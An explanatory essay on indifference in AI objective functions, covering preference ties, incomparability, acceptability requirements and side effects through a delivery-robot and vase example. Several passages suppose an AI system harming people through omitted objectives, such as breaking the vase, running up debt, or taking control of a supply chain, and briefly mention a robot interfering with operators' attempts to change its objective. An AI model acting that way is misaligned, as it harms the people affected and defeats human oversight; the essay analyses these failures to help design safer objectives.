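# Indifference and Acceptability Requirements in AI Objective Functions

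## What it means for an objective to be indifferent

An objective function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome an AI system might bring about. Designers build or train the system to make that number high. Depending on their field, they call the function a utility, a reward or (with the sign reversed) a cost. If two outcomes get the same number, the objective is indifferent between them, so the system may bring about either.

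Indifference is common and often useful. Nobody minds which of two identical lifts a robot takes, and some researchers build indifference in on purpose, for instance so that a system gains nothing by stopping people from switching it off. Indifference becomes a problem when an objective treats two outcomes as equal but the people affected would not. One remedy is an acceptability requirement, which says that every outcome the objective lets the system bring about must be at least as good, by those people's own values, as a chosen reference state, such as the system staying switched off. The subject draws on decision theory, which studies preference and choice, and on research into AI systems that damage things their designers never mentioned.

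In one well-known example, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A version with invented numbers shows the definitions at work. A robot has a parcel to deliver, and there are four possible outcomes:

- R: the robot stays parked.
- A: it delivers the parcel in 60 seconds and the vase is intact.
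- B: it delivers in 60 seconds and breaks the vase.
- D: it takes the short way through the vase and delivers in 50 seconds.

The room's owners value a delivery at 10, each second of the trip at −0.1 and a broken vase at −100. If v is their valuation, then v(R) = 0, v(A) = 10 − 6 = 4, v(B) = −96 and v(D) = −95.

### Preference, utility and ties

Decision theory starts from one comparison, "at least as good as", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls weak preference (x ≽ y). An agent strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. It is indifferent (x ∼ y) when both hold. Indifference is therefore a definite judgement that two things are equally good, which is different from having no view about them. Standard theory mostly rules out having no view by assuming completeness, the condition that for any two outcomes, the agent weakly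 prefers at least one to the other.

A utility function u represents these preferences if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). Two outcomes then have equal utility exactly when the agent is indifferent between them.

So far the numbers only rank outcomes, which isn't enough for reasoning about chance. The encyclopedia's entry compares a fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 to another between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. But if only the order matters, we can relabel the 5 as a 10, which raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first.

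Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used preferences over lotteries to define utilities whose averages are meaningful. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, so if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. These utilities still have no natural zero or unit, because a·u + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b. A score of 4 is therefore not enough on its own to determine whether an outcome is good.

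A system that maximises its objective picks from the set of best available outcomes, those x with x ≽ y for every available y. That set can have several members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that indifference gives no guidance among them, but adds that this does not make indifference irrational. The choice then depends on a tie-breaking rule, such as a random draw, the order in which a search visits the options, or a quirk of training. This rule can easily be an unintended result of how the code was written.

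The simplest objective for the delivery robot is "1 if delivered, otherwise 0". Outcomes A, B and D all score 1. If the robot picks among them at random with equal chances, the owners get (4 − 96 − 95)/3 on average, or about −62, which is worse than if they had left the robot parked.

### Where a tie comes from

Designers sometimes make an objective indifferent on purpose. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, contrasts two ways of asking for a good ambulance service. "Ambulances should quickly arrive" ranks every faster system above every slower one. Under "On average, within 10 minutes", a system that averages four minutes and one that averages nine both pass, and in the basic formulation of the engineering problem all designs that pass are equally desirable. Whoever writes the second requirement has decided, wisely or not, to ignore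 the difference between four and nine minutes.

A tie can also arise when two things that the objective does count offset each other at some exchange rate. Economists draw these ties as indifference curves. Jureta sketches such curves for a shop system, where more simultaneous users make up for fewer products on sale, and vice versa. A delivery is worth 100 seconds to the room's owners, so a delivery that takes exactly 100 seconds and spares the vase ties with the robot staying parked. The owners care about both the parcel and the time, so making the delivery one second faster or slower would break the tie.

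The worrying ties come from omission. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The vase has no term in the function, though nobody decided that it was worth nothing. The rate of exchange for an omitted thing is zero however much of it is at stake, so ten vases count for no more than one. Later work kept the vase and added other cases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for AI agents, includes a version modelled on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Be Considerate* (2021) cites Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is sent out for coffee and kills the people standing between it and the counter.

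The function itself does not show why it is indifferent. "1 if delivered" gives A and B the same number whether its author considered the vase and judged it worthless or never noticed it. Telling these cases apart requires asking the people concerned what they value and comparing their answers with the objective.

### What a bare goal leaves open

A paper from the older tradition of AI planning gives good reason to doubt that the fault lies in the instruction, i.e. that "deliver the parcel" is a good goal and the robot with the 0-or-1 objective has merely taken it literally.

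*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) defines a goal as a preference that holds other things equal. It divides each outcome into whether the goal holds (g or not-g) and everything else, called the residual (b). Then g is a goal if (g, b) ≽ (not-g, b) for every b that is possible with both g and not-g, and a strict goal if at least one of those preferences is strict.

In the robot example, leaving time aside, the goal ranks delivery at least as high as no delivery when the vase is in the same state in both cases. It does not rank B against R, because the state of the vase differs between them, or A against B, because the goal holds in both. Wellman and Doyle prove that, if every combination of attributes is a possible outcome, a set of goals implies exactly those comparisons on which all preference orders that respect the goals agree. Quite different orders respect this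 goal. The owners' v does, because a delivery always adds 10 when time and vase are held fixed, and so does the 0-or-1 objective. Yet v puts staying parked 96 points above B, while the 0-or-1 objective puts B above staying parked.

So turning the goal into a number adds two claims that nobody made. One is that a broken vase is as good as a whole one, and the other is that a delivery with a broken vase is better than no delivery. Wellman and Doyle object to two-valued utilities for much the same reason. In their example, a hungry monkey has the goal of having bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel, and many are worse than many outcomes without bananas.

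There is some dispute about what "other things equal" covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) distinguishes a reading on which all else is equal from one on which all else is normal, using the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not when the red is poisoned. People who ask for a parcel probably have the second reading in mind and want it brought in the usual way, without breakages. Amodei and colleagues similarly say that the designer should have formalised the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The choice of reading makes little difference for the robot, since neither gives it grounds to rank B above R.

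### Ten seconds against a vase

An objective that ignores the vase does not generally leave the vase's fate to chance, although a random tie-break would spare it half the time if A and B were the only options.

Suppose the designer notices that the robot dawdles and subtracts 0.01 per second of the trip.

| Outcome | Result | Owners' value v | "1 if delivered" | The same, minus 0.01 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
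| R | parked, vase intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | delivered in 60 s, vase intact | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | delivered in 60 s, vase broken | −96 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | delivered in 50 s, vase broken | −95 | 1 | 0.5 |

D alone now scores highest, so the robot breaks the vase every time. Yet the new objective is as indifferent to the vase as the old one. Wellman and Doyle define preference as neutral about an attribute if any two outcomes that differ only in that attribute are equally good, and A and B, which differ only in the vase, still tie at 0.4. But the robot's choice between A and D also involves a difference in time, which the objective scores.

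The size of that number hardly matters. At a millionth of a point per second, D would still score ten millionths of a point higher, which is enough for a maximiser to choose it. Amodei and colleagues likewise warn of major disruption to the environment for the sake of "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". If the detour had been quicker, the same objective would have spared the vase every time, for a reason equally unrelated to the vase.

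The designer's correction was accurate, which I find the most instructive point in the table. Wherever the vase is intact, the new objective is one tenth of v, so the terms it includes, the value of a delivery and the penalty for each second, are in the right proportion. Yet the owners go from an average of −62 to a guaranteed −95, because the correction removed the ties that had sometimes saved the vase by luck.

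### The requirement

To state what went wrong in general terms takes three further notions. The tolerated set T contains the outcomes that a specification lets the system bring about. For a maximiser these are all the optima. For a satisficer, a system that settles for anything good enough (the idea is Herbert Simon's), they are all the outcomes at or above its threshold. The reference state r is the outcome against which people judge the others. An outcome is acceptable if it is at least as good as r by the stakeholders' own values. The acceptability requirement is then:

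for every x in T, v(x) ≥ v(r).

Authors in different fields state similar conditions. Jureta sets thresholds below which a design is unacceptable. Amodei and colleagues consider starting from a policy known to be safe but suboptimal and looking for improvements on it. Philosophers have long defined "good" in a related way. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call a state of affairs good if it is better than some state that is neither better nor worse than its own negation.

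With the parked robot as the reference state R, v(R) = 0. Under the first objective, "1 if delivered", T contains A, B and D, and two of the three fall below v(R). Under the second, which adds a penalty for time, T contains only D, which fails the requirement. A satisficer that accepts any score of 0.4 or more on the second objective again tolerates all three. If the designer also subtracts 1 for a broken vase, B drops to −0.6 and D to −0.5, so a maximiser tolerates only A and the requirement holds. Subtracting only 0.05 would not be enough, because D would still score 0.45 and stay in T.

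The condition must hold for every member of T, rather than for their average, because the tie-breaking rule lies outside the objective and may select any of them. The condition only compares two values of v, so it does not depend on the scale's zero point or units. It therefore does not require an absolute measure of goodness, which utility theory does not supply.

An objective can meet the requirement and still be indifferent between some outcomes. One that gave equal scores to a 60-second delivery and a 90-second one, both with the vase intact, would pass, because both are acceptable to the owners, who value them at 4 and 1. An objective that allowed only the parked robot would also pass, even though the parcel would never arrive. The requirement sets a minimum, and any reason to do better has to come from the rest of the objective.

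## Equal in value, or not comparable

The owners of the vase could put a number on everything that mattered to them. But when a designer asks people to compare two outcomes, they often say "I have no preference". They might mean that the outcomes are equally good, that they cannot compare them, or that they have not yet worked out which they prefer. Giving both outcomes the same score is correct only if they mean that the outcomes are equally good.

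Suppose another household has the same robot, but the parcel contains medicine for someone in pain and the vase belonged to the owner's grandmother. The owner likes outcome A best, where the medicine arrives and the vase survives. But she says she has no preference between R, where the robot stays parked and the medicine does not arrive, and B, where the medicine arrives after 60 seconds and the vase breaks.

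### The small-improvement test

Outcome D lets the designer check what she means, because it is the same as B except that the medicine arrives ten seconds sooner. The test has three steps:

1. Confirm that she prefers neither R nor B to the other.
2. Confirm that she prefers D to B.
3. Ask her to compare D with R.

If R and B are equally good, anything better than B is also better than R. D is better than B, so she must prefer D to R. Suppose she doesn't, because the ten seconds are welcome but don't help her choose between the medicine and the vase. Then R and B were not equally good for her. She neither prefers one to the other nor likes them equally, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a preferential gap in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

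According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a version that does not rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Chang compares two very different careers while varying the salary of one. That career is better than the other if its salary is high enough and worse if its salary is low enough. Chang assumes that a one-dollar raise can never take it from worse to better, so at some salary in between it must be neither. The two careers cannot be equal at that salary, because fifty cents less would then make the first career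 worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise would take it from worse to better, contradicting the assumption.

### Why people fail the test

The simplest explanation is that the owner has a preference but doesn't know it, perhaps because she doesn't know how much pain the patient is in. Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain every case. Someone who has just tasted a coffee and a tea knows everything relevant about which tastes better to her, yet she can find that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. Chang admits that a sceptic could accept this for drinks and still insist that questions about careers have answers nobody has found. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) suggests asking whether the choice would still be difficult if you knew all the relevant facts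 and exactly what you valued.

Philosophers disagree about how two options are related when neither is better and they are not equal. Raz thinks they are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them is true. Chang thinks they can be comparable in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She considers a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, gets slightly worse in a single respect at each step, and ends with one so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that such a small change cannot make two comparable artists incomparable. Working back up the line, she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

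John Broome attributes these cases to vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, report his example of comparing churches with Stonehenge. Some churches are clearly more impressive than Stonehenge, some are clearly less impressive, and for those in between it is indeterminate whether they are more impressive. Broome's main argument relies on a "collapsing principle" about comparisons, and other philosophers have produced many counterexamples to it. Still, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness, and she argues against the vagueness view separately.

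These views have different consequences for rational choice. Chang holds that a choice between two options is justified only if they are comparable, so a choice between options on a par can be justified, but a choice between incomparable options cannot. Amartya Sen requires only that no other option be better, so either choice would do. A designer can leave most of this open. Whether Raz, Chang or Broome is right, nobody can truthfully tell the robot that R and B are equal, and learning more about the medicine or the vase would not produce a ranking. If the ranking is missing only because of ignorance, however, more information might supply it.

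### What a single number adds

A preferential gap violates completeness, because the owner neither weakly prefers R to B nor B to R. Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), worked out how much of utility theory survives without it. Under suitable versions of the other axioms there is still a function u, which values lotteries by averaging, such that:

x ≻ y implies u(x) > u(y), and x ∼ y implies u(x) = u(y).

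These implications hold in only one direction, so a higher score no longer means that the agent prefers the outcome. Very different functions can also fit the same preferences.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose the medicine scores 100 points minus one for each second it takes, and an intact vase scores w points. Then R scores w, A scores 40 + w, B scores 40 and D scores 50. The owner is sure only that w is between 20 and 80. For every value in that range, A ranks first and D ranks above B, which matches her own ranking. But R ranks above both B and D if w is 80, and below both if w is 20.

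A designer who needs a single number has to pick a value for w. Setting w at 40 makes R and B tie, which seems to match her "no preference". But D then beats R by 10 points, so if the robot cannot spare the vase, it will always break it. Setting w at 50 makes R tie with D instead, and R then beats B. No value makes R tie with both, because D and B have different scores. A real-valued objective therefore always ranks R against at least one of them, even if it ties R with the other, and she agreed to neither the ranking nor the tie.

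Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that utility functions can only approximate human preferences, and they cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete. They suggest alternatives such as rewards with several components or utilities that are intervals. A simple example is to keep the whole range for w and count one outcome as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high for every w from 20 to 80. This reproduces all of the owner's answers, including the pairs she doesn't rank.

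### Trading into a loss

The main argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can trade itself into a loss. This is a money-pump argument, a type that Johan Gustafsson examines in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Such an argument describes a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the offers in advance.

Suppose the owner has scheduled plan D. Someone offers to switch her to R, and she may accept, since she does not prefer D to R. The same person then offers to switch her from R to B, and again she may accept. She now has B, although she prefers D and could have kept it. If she then pays a penny to get D back, she is where she started with a penny less, and the cycle can repeat. Her gaps permit the first two swaps but do not make her want them, whereas someone who preferred D to B, B to R and R to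 D would want all three.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley points out that money-pump conclusions are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions about how agents choose. An agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that it likes strictly less than one it has turned down. The owner turned down D when she switched to R, so she now refuses B. She ends up with D or R, neither of which is worse than the plan she started with. Refusing B goes against none of her preferences, since she never preferred B to R.

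The dispute is about whether past options may affect a present choice. Gustafsson assumes that what is rational depends only on the options still ahead, so the fact that D was once available cannot count against switching from R to B. Broome disagrees for a similar case, arguing that in choosing law over music you also choose law over any worse musical career, and that you can reverse this only by repudiating your earlier decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also side with Thornley, and cite work by Petersen that turns the reply into a formal choice rule. I think the reply succeeds as a defence against this pump, since the owner can easily remember what she turned down. But it makes her later choices depend on the order of the offers, so she may look to an observer as if she had a complete ranking all along.

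It is less clear whether anyone could build a useful system with incomplete preferences. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* finds completeness reasonable and asks for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Some researchers propose giving agents incomplete preferences about being shut down, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale.

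### When no ranking fits

Sometimes people hold principles that no ranking can satisfy together. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes examples from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. One theorem, by Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles that can conflict over populations like these:

- P1 is a group of people who are all very well off.
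- P2 has the same people, slightly better off, plus a great many others whose lives are barely worth living.
- P3 has as many people as P2, all equally well off at a low level, though better off than the worst-off in P2.
- P4 is P3 with everyone slightly better off, though still at a low level.

P2 seems at least as good as P1, because the original people gain and the extra lives are worth living. P3 seems at least as good as P2 because it is equal and raises the welfare of so many people. P4 is better than P3 because everyone gains. Yet many people also think that P1 is at least as good as P4, because no number of lives barely worth living outweighs a group of excellent ones. A function that respected all four judgements would need

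u(P4) > u(P3) ≥ u(P2) ≥ u(P1) ≥ u(P4),

which is impossible.

Eckersley then asks how much uncertainty it takes to escape the contradiction. One approach is a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. Leaving only P1 and P4 unranked does not work, because the other three judgements still put P4 above P1 by transitivity. The objective must leave at least two of the judgements open. Another approach gives each judgement a probability of being correct. No ranking satisfies all four judgements, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a circle of n + 1 judgements, at least one must be 1/(n + 1) or more.

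He recommends uncertain objectives of this kind for high-stakes systems. When such a system cannot rank its options, it could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, though he considers none of these ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove this, and a gap alone would not guarantee it, because an agent with a gap between disabling its operators and leaving them alone could do either.

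One objection is that we should give up one of the principles. Michael Huemer, for instance, defends the view that enough lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build any such view into a system while people disagree so much. A contributor to the forum discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that a utility function is a reasonable compromise because no system can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the four populations, where at least one judgement must be rejected, but less so for the owner of the vase, whose answers are consistent, though incomplete.

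### Hard choices and the limits of objectives

Goodman argues more broadly that AI cannot resolve hard choices and that people should not ask it to. He reasons that machine learning needs an objective that gives each result a single number, and one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. If some options are on a par, no such objective can represent them. His main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates, whose designers have to choose a definition of fairness. He cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three plausible conditions for fairness generally cannot all hold at once. He concludes that certain definitions are on a par, and that people have to commit to one.

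The proof does not establish parity, because two conditions can be incompatible even if one is more important. Goodman's argument also applies only to objectives that produce a single number. The range for w is just as mathematical and does represent the owner's gap, but it does not determine her choice.

Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots cannot settle hard choices by making commitments, as Chang thinks people can, but they doubt that designers can settle them in advance either. If a designer programs the robot always to choose B over R, it will face a new hard choice when offered a slightly improved version of R. They also note that parity is not transitive, since D can be on a par with R, and R with B, while D is better than B. Training data would therefore need to describe how pairs of options compare, making it far more complex than data that gives each option a score. Finally,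 they consider a simpler solution, in which the robot treats both options as good enough and flips a coin.

### Coherence without acceptability

Even if every rational agent had to have complete and coherent preferences, we could infer almost nothing from this about whether its behaviour was acceptable. An objective that scores every outcome 0, for example, is complete and transitive. Every outcome is optimal, so the robot is coherent and maximises its objective whether it parks, delivers safely or breaks the vase. But its tolerated set contains B and D, which the original owners ranked far below leaving the robot parked.

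We can't rule out exact ties, because people write objectives like "1 if delivered" and leave other things out. An objective drawn at random from a continuous distribution has no exact ties, with probability 1, but people don't choose objectives that way. Banning ties for first place would not help much, since with the penalty for time, D was the only optimum and the robot still broke the vase.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same criticism of expected utility theory in general. The theory describes how an agent can pursue its preferences consistently, but it gives very little guidance on which preferences are worth having. They propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected would negotiate.

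### What to ask and what to write down

To find out what the owner means, a designer can put the questions in this order:

1. Ask whether R and B are equally good, whether she cannot compare them, or whether she has not decided yet. A single "no preference" option would merge these answers.
2. Add a small bonus to R and then, separately, to B. It must be something she can notice and values on its own, because an imperceptible bonus can make equal outcomes look like a gap. If it decides the matter whichever side it is on, R and B are equal or very nearly so.
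3. If it doesn't, ask what she would need to know to decide. Give her that information if possible, and repeat the test.
4. If no information would help, change the delivery time until she does have a preference. With the numbers above, she would give up the vase for medicine that arrives in under 20 seconds, and would keep the vase if delivery took more than 80. Those two limits give the range for w.

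If R and B are equal, the designer can give them the same score and use any tie-breaking rule. If she doesn't yet know how they compare, the specification should mark the comparison as provisional, perhaps with a probability for each ranking, and require the robot to ask her before acting on it. If there is a gap in her preferences between R and B, the specification should keep the range for w and state separately what the robot may do when no option is best across the whole range.

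The acceptability requirement is met only by outcomes at least as good as R. Outcome B does not qualify, because R scores higher whenever w is above 40, and D does not qualify either. A weaker condition, "not worse than R", would admit both. The stronger requirement is safer here because an owner who cannot compare the outcomes has not agreed to lose the vase. If she says she would be happy with either, the robot can flip a coin, because permission to choose does not require the outcomes to be equal.

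Without that permission, a robot that cannot spare the vase should phone her, an option that Laitinen and Sahlgren mention for delivery robots. But waiting for her answer is itself outcome R, because the robot stays parked and the medicine does not arrive. She should therefore also decide beforehand what the robot does if she cannot be reached.

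## Finding what the objective leaves out

A designer can ask the owner about her grandmother's vase only after noticing it. Most of what a robot could disturb never comes up in conversation, so the objective omits it. These omissions produce unstated indifference, where the objective ranks outcomes equally even though nobody decided that it should.

A designer who notices that a robot might break a vase can add a penalty for breaking it to the objective. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such disruption. They expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want.

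In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made the stronger claim that if a system optimises over many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The robot that broke the vase to save ten seconds is a small example.

### A shared budget

Extreme values arise because the things an objective counts and the things it omits often draw on the same resource. For the delivery robot the resource was time, but money, floor space and electricity work the same way. The robot keeps sacrificing what the objective omits as long as doing so improves its score even slightly.

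Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this into a theorem. Their model has the following parts:

- A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility U(s) rises with every attribute.
- Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. The function C also rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of a common limit.
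- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective, called the proxy, rises with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest.
- The robot changes the state gradually and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly to free up room under the limit, then use that room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

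Being at the floor need not be bad, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it can be arbitrarily bad. For every incomplete proxy and every level of utility u, a low enough floor for an omitted attribute guarantees that optimising the proxy eventually brings people's utility down to u or below, if and only if the set of possible states worth at least u is compact for every u. Compact here means that the set is bounded, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u.

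Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of the limit used. The sets are compact if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, every ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some positive number, and every sensitivity tends to zero without ever rising as its attribute grows.

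Their own example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, total utility first rises and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two attributes go into the proxy.

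### Two attributes with numbers

Suppose the owners let the delivery robot pay for extra courier services from their bank account, which holds £400. Let x be the services bought and y the balance left, both in hundreds of pounds, so that x + y ≤ 4. The owners value both, with each further £100 of either worth half as much as the one before:

U(x, y) = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y).

The robot's objective is just x.

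| Services x (the robot's score) | Balance y | Change in the owners' utility since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.95 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.94 |

The first £200 the robot spends makes the owners better off, and the second £200 cancels the gain. After that, the robot runs up a debt. Its score rises at the same rate throughout. An owner who checked only during the first half of the spending would conclude that the objective was good.

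The outcome depends heavily on how low the bank lets the balance go. If the bank doesn't allow it below £200, the robot stops at the state the owners like best, and the omission does no harm. With no overdraft, the owners end up no better off than they began. With a £400 overdraft, they reach the bottom row. The theorem guarantees an arbitrarily large loss only if the omitted attribute can fall arbitrarily far. A designer who cannot write a term for something may therefore still be able to limit how much of it the robot can use.

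The result also depends on diminishing returns. If the owners always valued £100 of services as much as £300 of savings, then U = 3x + y, which equals 2x + 4 when the robot spends the whole budget. More spending would then always help them, however much debt they had, but few households value money this way.

Another assumption is that C rises with every attribute, meaning that giving up any omitted thing frees something the robot can use. This fails if, for example, a clear hallway makes deliveries faster, because then even an objective that counts only deliveries gives the robot a reason to keep the hallway clear. And if an omitted variable has no connection to the score, such as which side of the doormat the parcel lands on, nothing pushes it to an extreme.

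Finally, the theorem is about a proxy for which more is always better. The owners could instead ask for exactly £200 of services, with the objective −(x − 2)². The robot then has no reason to run up a debt, but the objective still tolerates one, because buying £200 of services and wasting £600 gets a perfect score. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, finds a further problem when chance affects the result. The expected score is

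E[−(x − 2)²] = −Var(x) − (E[x] − 2)²,

so even if x is right on average, the robot gains by making it less variable. The post's own example is a factory that should make 15 widgets, where an AI might build excess capacity or take control of its supply chain to be surer of the number. The algebra is correct, but it only establishes an incentive. How far a system would act on it depends on what it is able to do and what else its objective counts.

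### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to prevent the loss. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy equal to U with those attributes held fixed, so any gain in the robot's score is an equal gain for the people. But in the bank example, this rule stops the robot from buying anything, because the balance has to stay at £400, which is the whole budget. To do any good, the robot needs either some unused budget or at least two counted attributes it can trade against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

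The other remedy is for people to replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes before the first check, so the only safe policy is to switch that robot off immediately. The two researchers therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only to increase included ones. Then, if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, small increases in the proxy also increase utility.

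At the start of the bank example, services are sixteen times as sensitive as savings, so an objective that counts only services is right at first. The two sensitivities become equal at £200 each, and the owners have to stop the robot there. They can do this only if the robot works slowly enough for them to react and doesn't interfere with their attempts to change its objective.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each check, people put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and the robot holds all the others fixed. The process then converges to the best possible state.

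In this model, people know how much they care about every attribute, and their only difficulty is fitting them all into the proxy. An owner who has never thought about the vase can't say how much she cares about it and doesn't know to check on it.

### "Nothing else changes"

Software engineers face a similar problem when they specify a procedure by its postcondition, a statement that must be true when the procedure finishes. Suppose the postcondition is that a parcel's record reads "delivered". A program that updates the record and also erases the customer's address satisfies this postcondition, because a specification permits any change to variables it does not mention. This is a form of the frame problem, which originally concerned how to describe an action in logic without listing everything the action leaves unchanged. Amodei and colleagues suggest in a footnote that side effects are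 related to the frame problem.

*On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the frame problem as it arises in software. The standard fix is a frame clause, which adds to the postcondition a requirement that nothing else changes. In *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, Meyer (2015) still counted framing among the most vexing open problems in checking that programs are correct. His method infers the frame clauses from the postconditions, so that engineers don't have to write them, and separately computes which properties the program actually changes. The method reverses the default, so any variable the specification doesn't mention has to stay the same.

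A delivery robot could not obey such a clause. Any trip drains its battery and wears the carpet a little, and people walk about and the light fades while it works. A program's variables form a known list, and nothing else changes them while a simple program runs. A room has no known list of everything that can change, and the robot is not the only thing that changes it.

Relaxing the clause into a penalty for any difference from the initial state doesn't solve the problem because, as Amodei and colleagues note, the agent would then resist changes from every source, including natural processes and other people's actions. They add that the result could depend on how the agent represents the world, since a spinning fan might count as either constant or always changing. Penalising only changes the agent causes is more promising, but the designer must then specify what would have happened without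 the agent, which requires a reference state.

Some unrequested changes are also welcome, and Amodei and colleagues say there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A designer could instead list by hand the things that must not change, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes this approach as labour-intensive and brittle.

### When nobody wrote the world model

An automated planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using a model of what each action does. People have often built the model and the goal together by hand, so whoever wrote the goal knew every term in the model. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that omissions will become more common when the model is learned from data. They describe six situations in which people leave something out of a goal or misstate it:

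1. They don't realise that the side effect can happen. Building the model by hand might have made them think about the vase.
2. They misunderstand a term in the model, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
3. They don't know which terms the model contains, so they cannot express everything they want.
4. The model has no term for the side effect.
5. The model wrongly shows the side effect to be impossible, and they rely on it.
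6. They expect the system to fill in the gaps with common sense, as a person would.

A learned model makes the first three more likely because the person who writes the goal did not choose the model's terms or study the situation closely. It could also make the sixth more likely if it brings automated planning to people with no training in planning. These arguments are plausible, but the three researchers made them in a position paper and did not measure how often people make such omissions.

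Learned models may also have an advantage, because a general-purpose model could have a very large vocabulary, and a planner could use its terms for things outside the goal to notice side effects. In an earlier experiment by Klassen, McIlraith, Muise and Xu, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal is only to reach the factory, but the model records which squares are oily, so the planner can find a route on which the truck cleans up a few of them. The researchers had put the oil into that model by hand. A learned model would help in the same way only if it had learned about the oil, even though oil is irrelevant to reaching the factory.

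### An audit of attributes

A designer can look for unstated indifference by listing who and what the system might affect, and then checking which differences the objective ignores.

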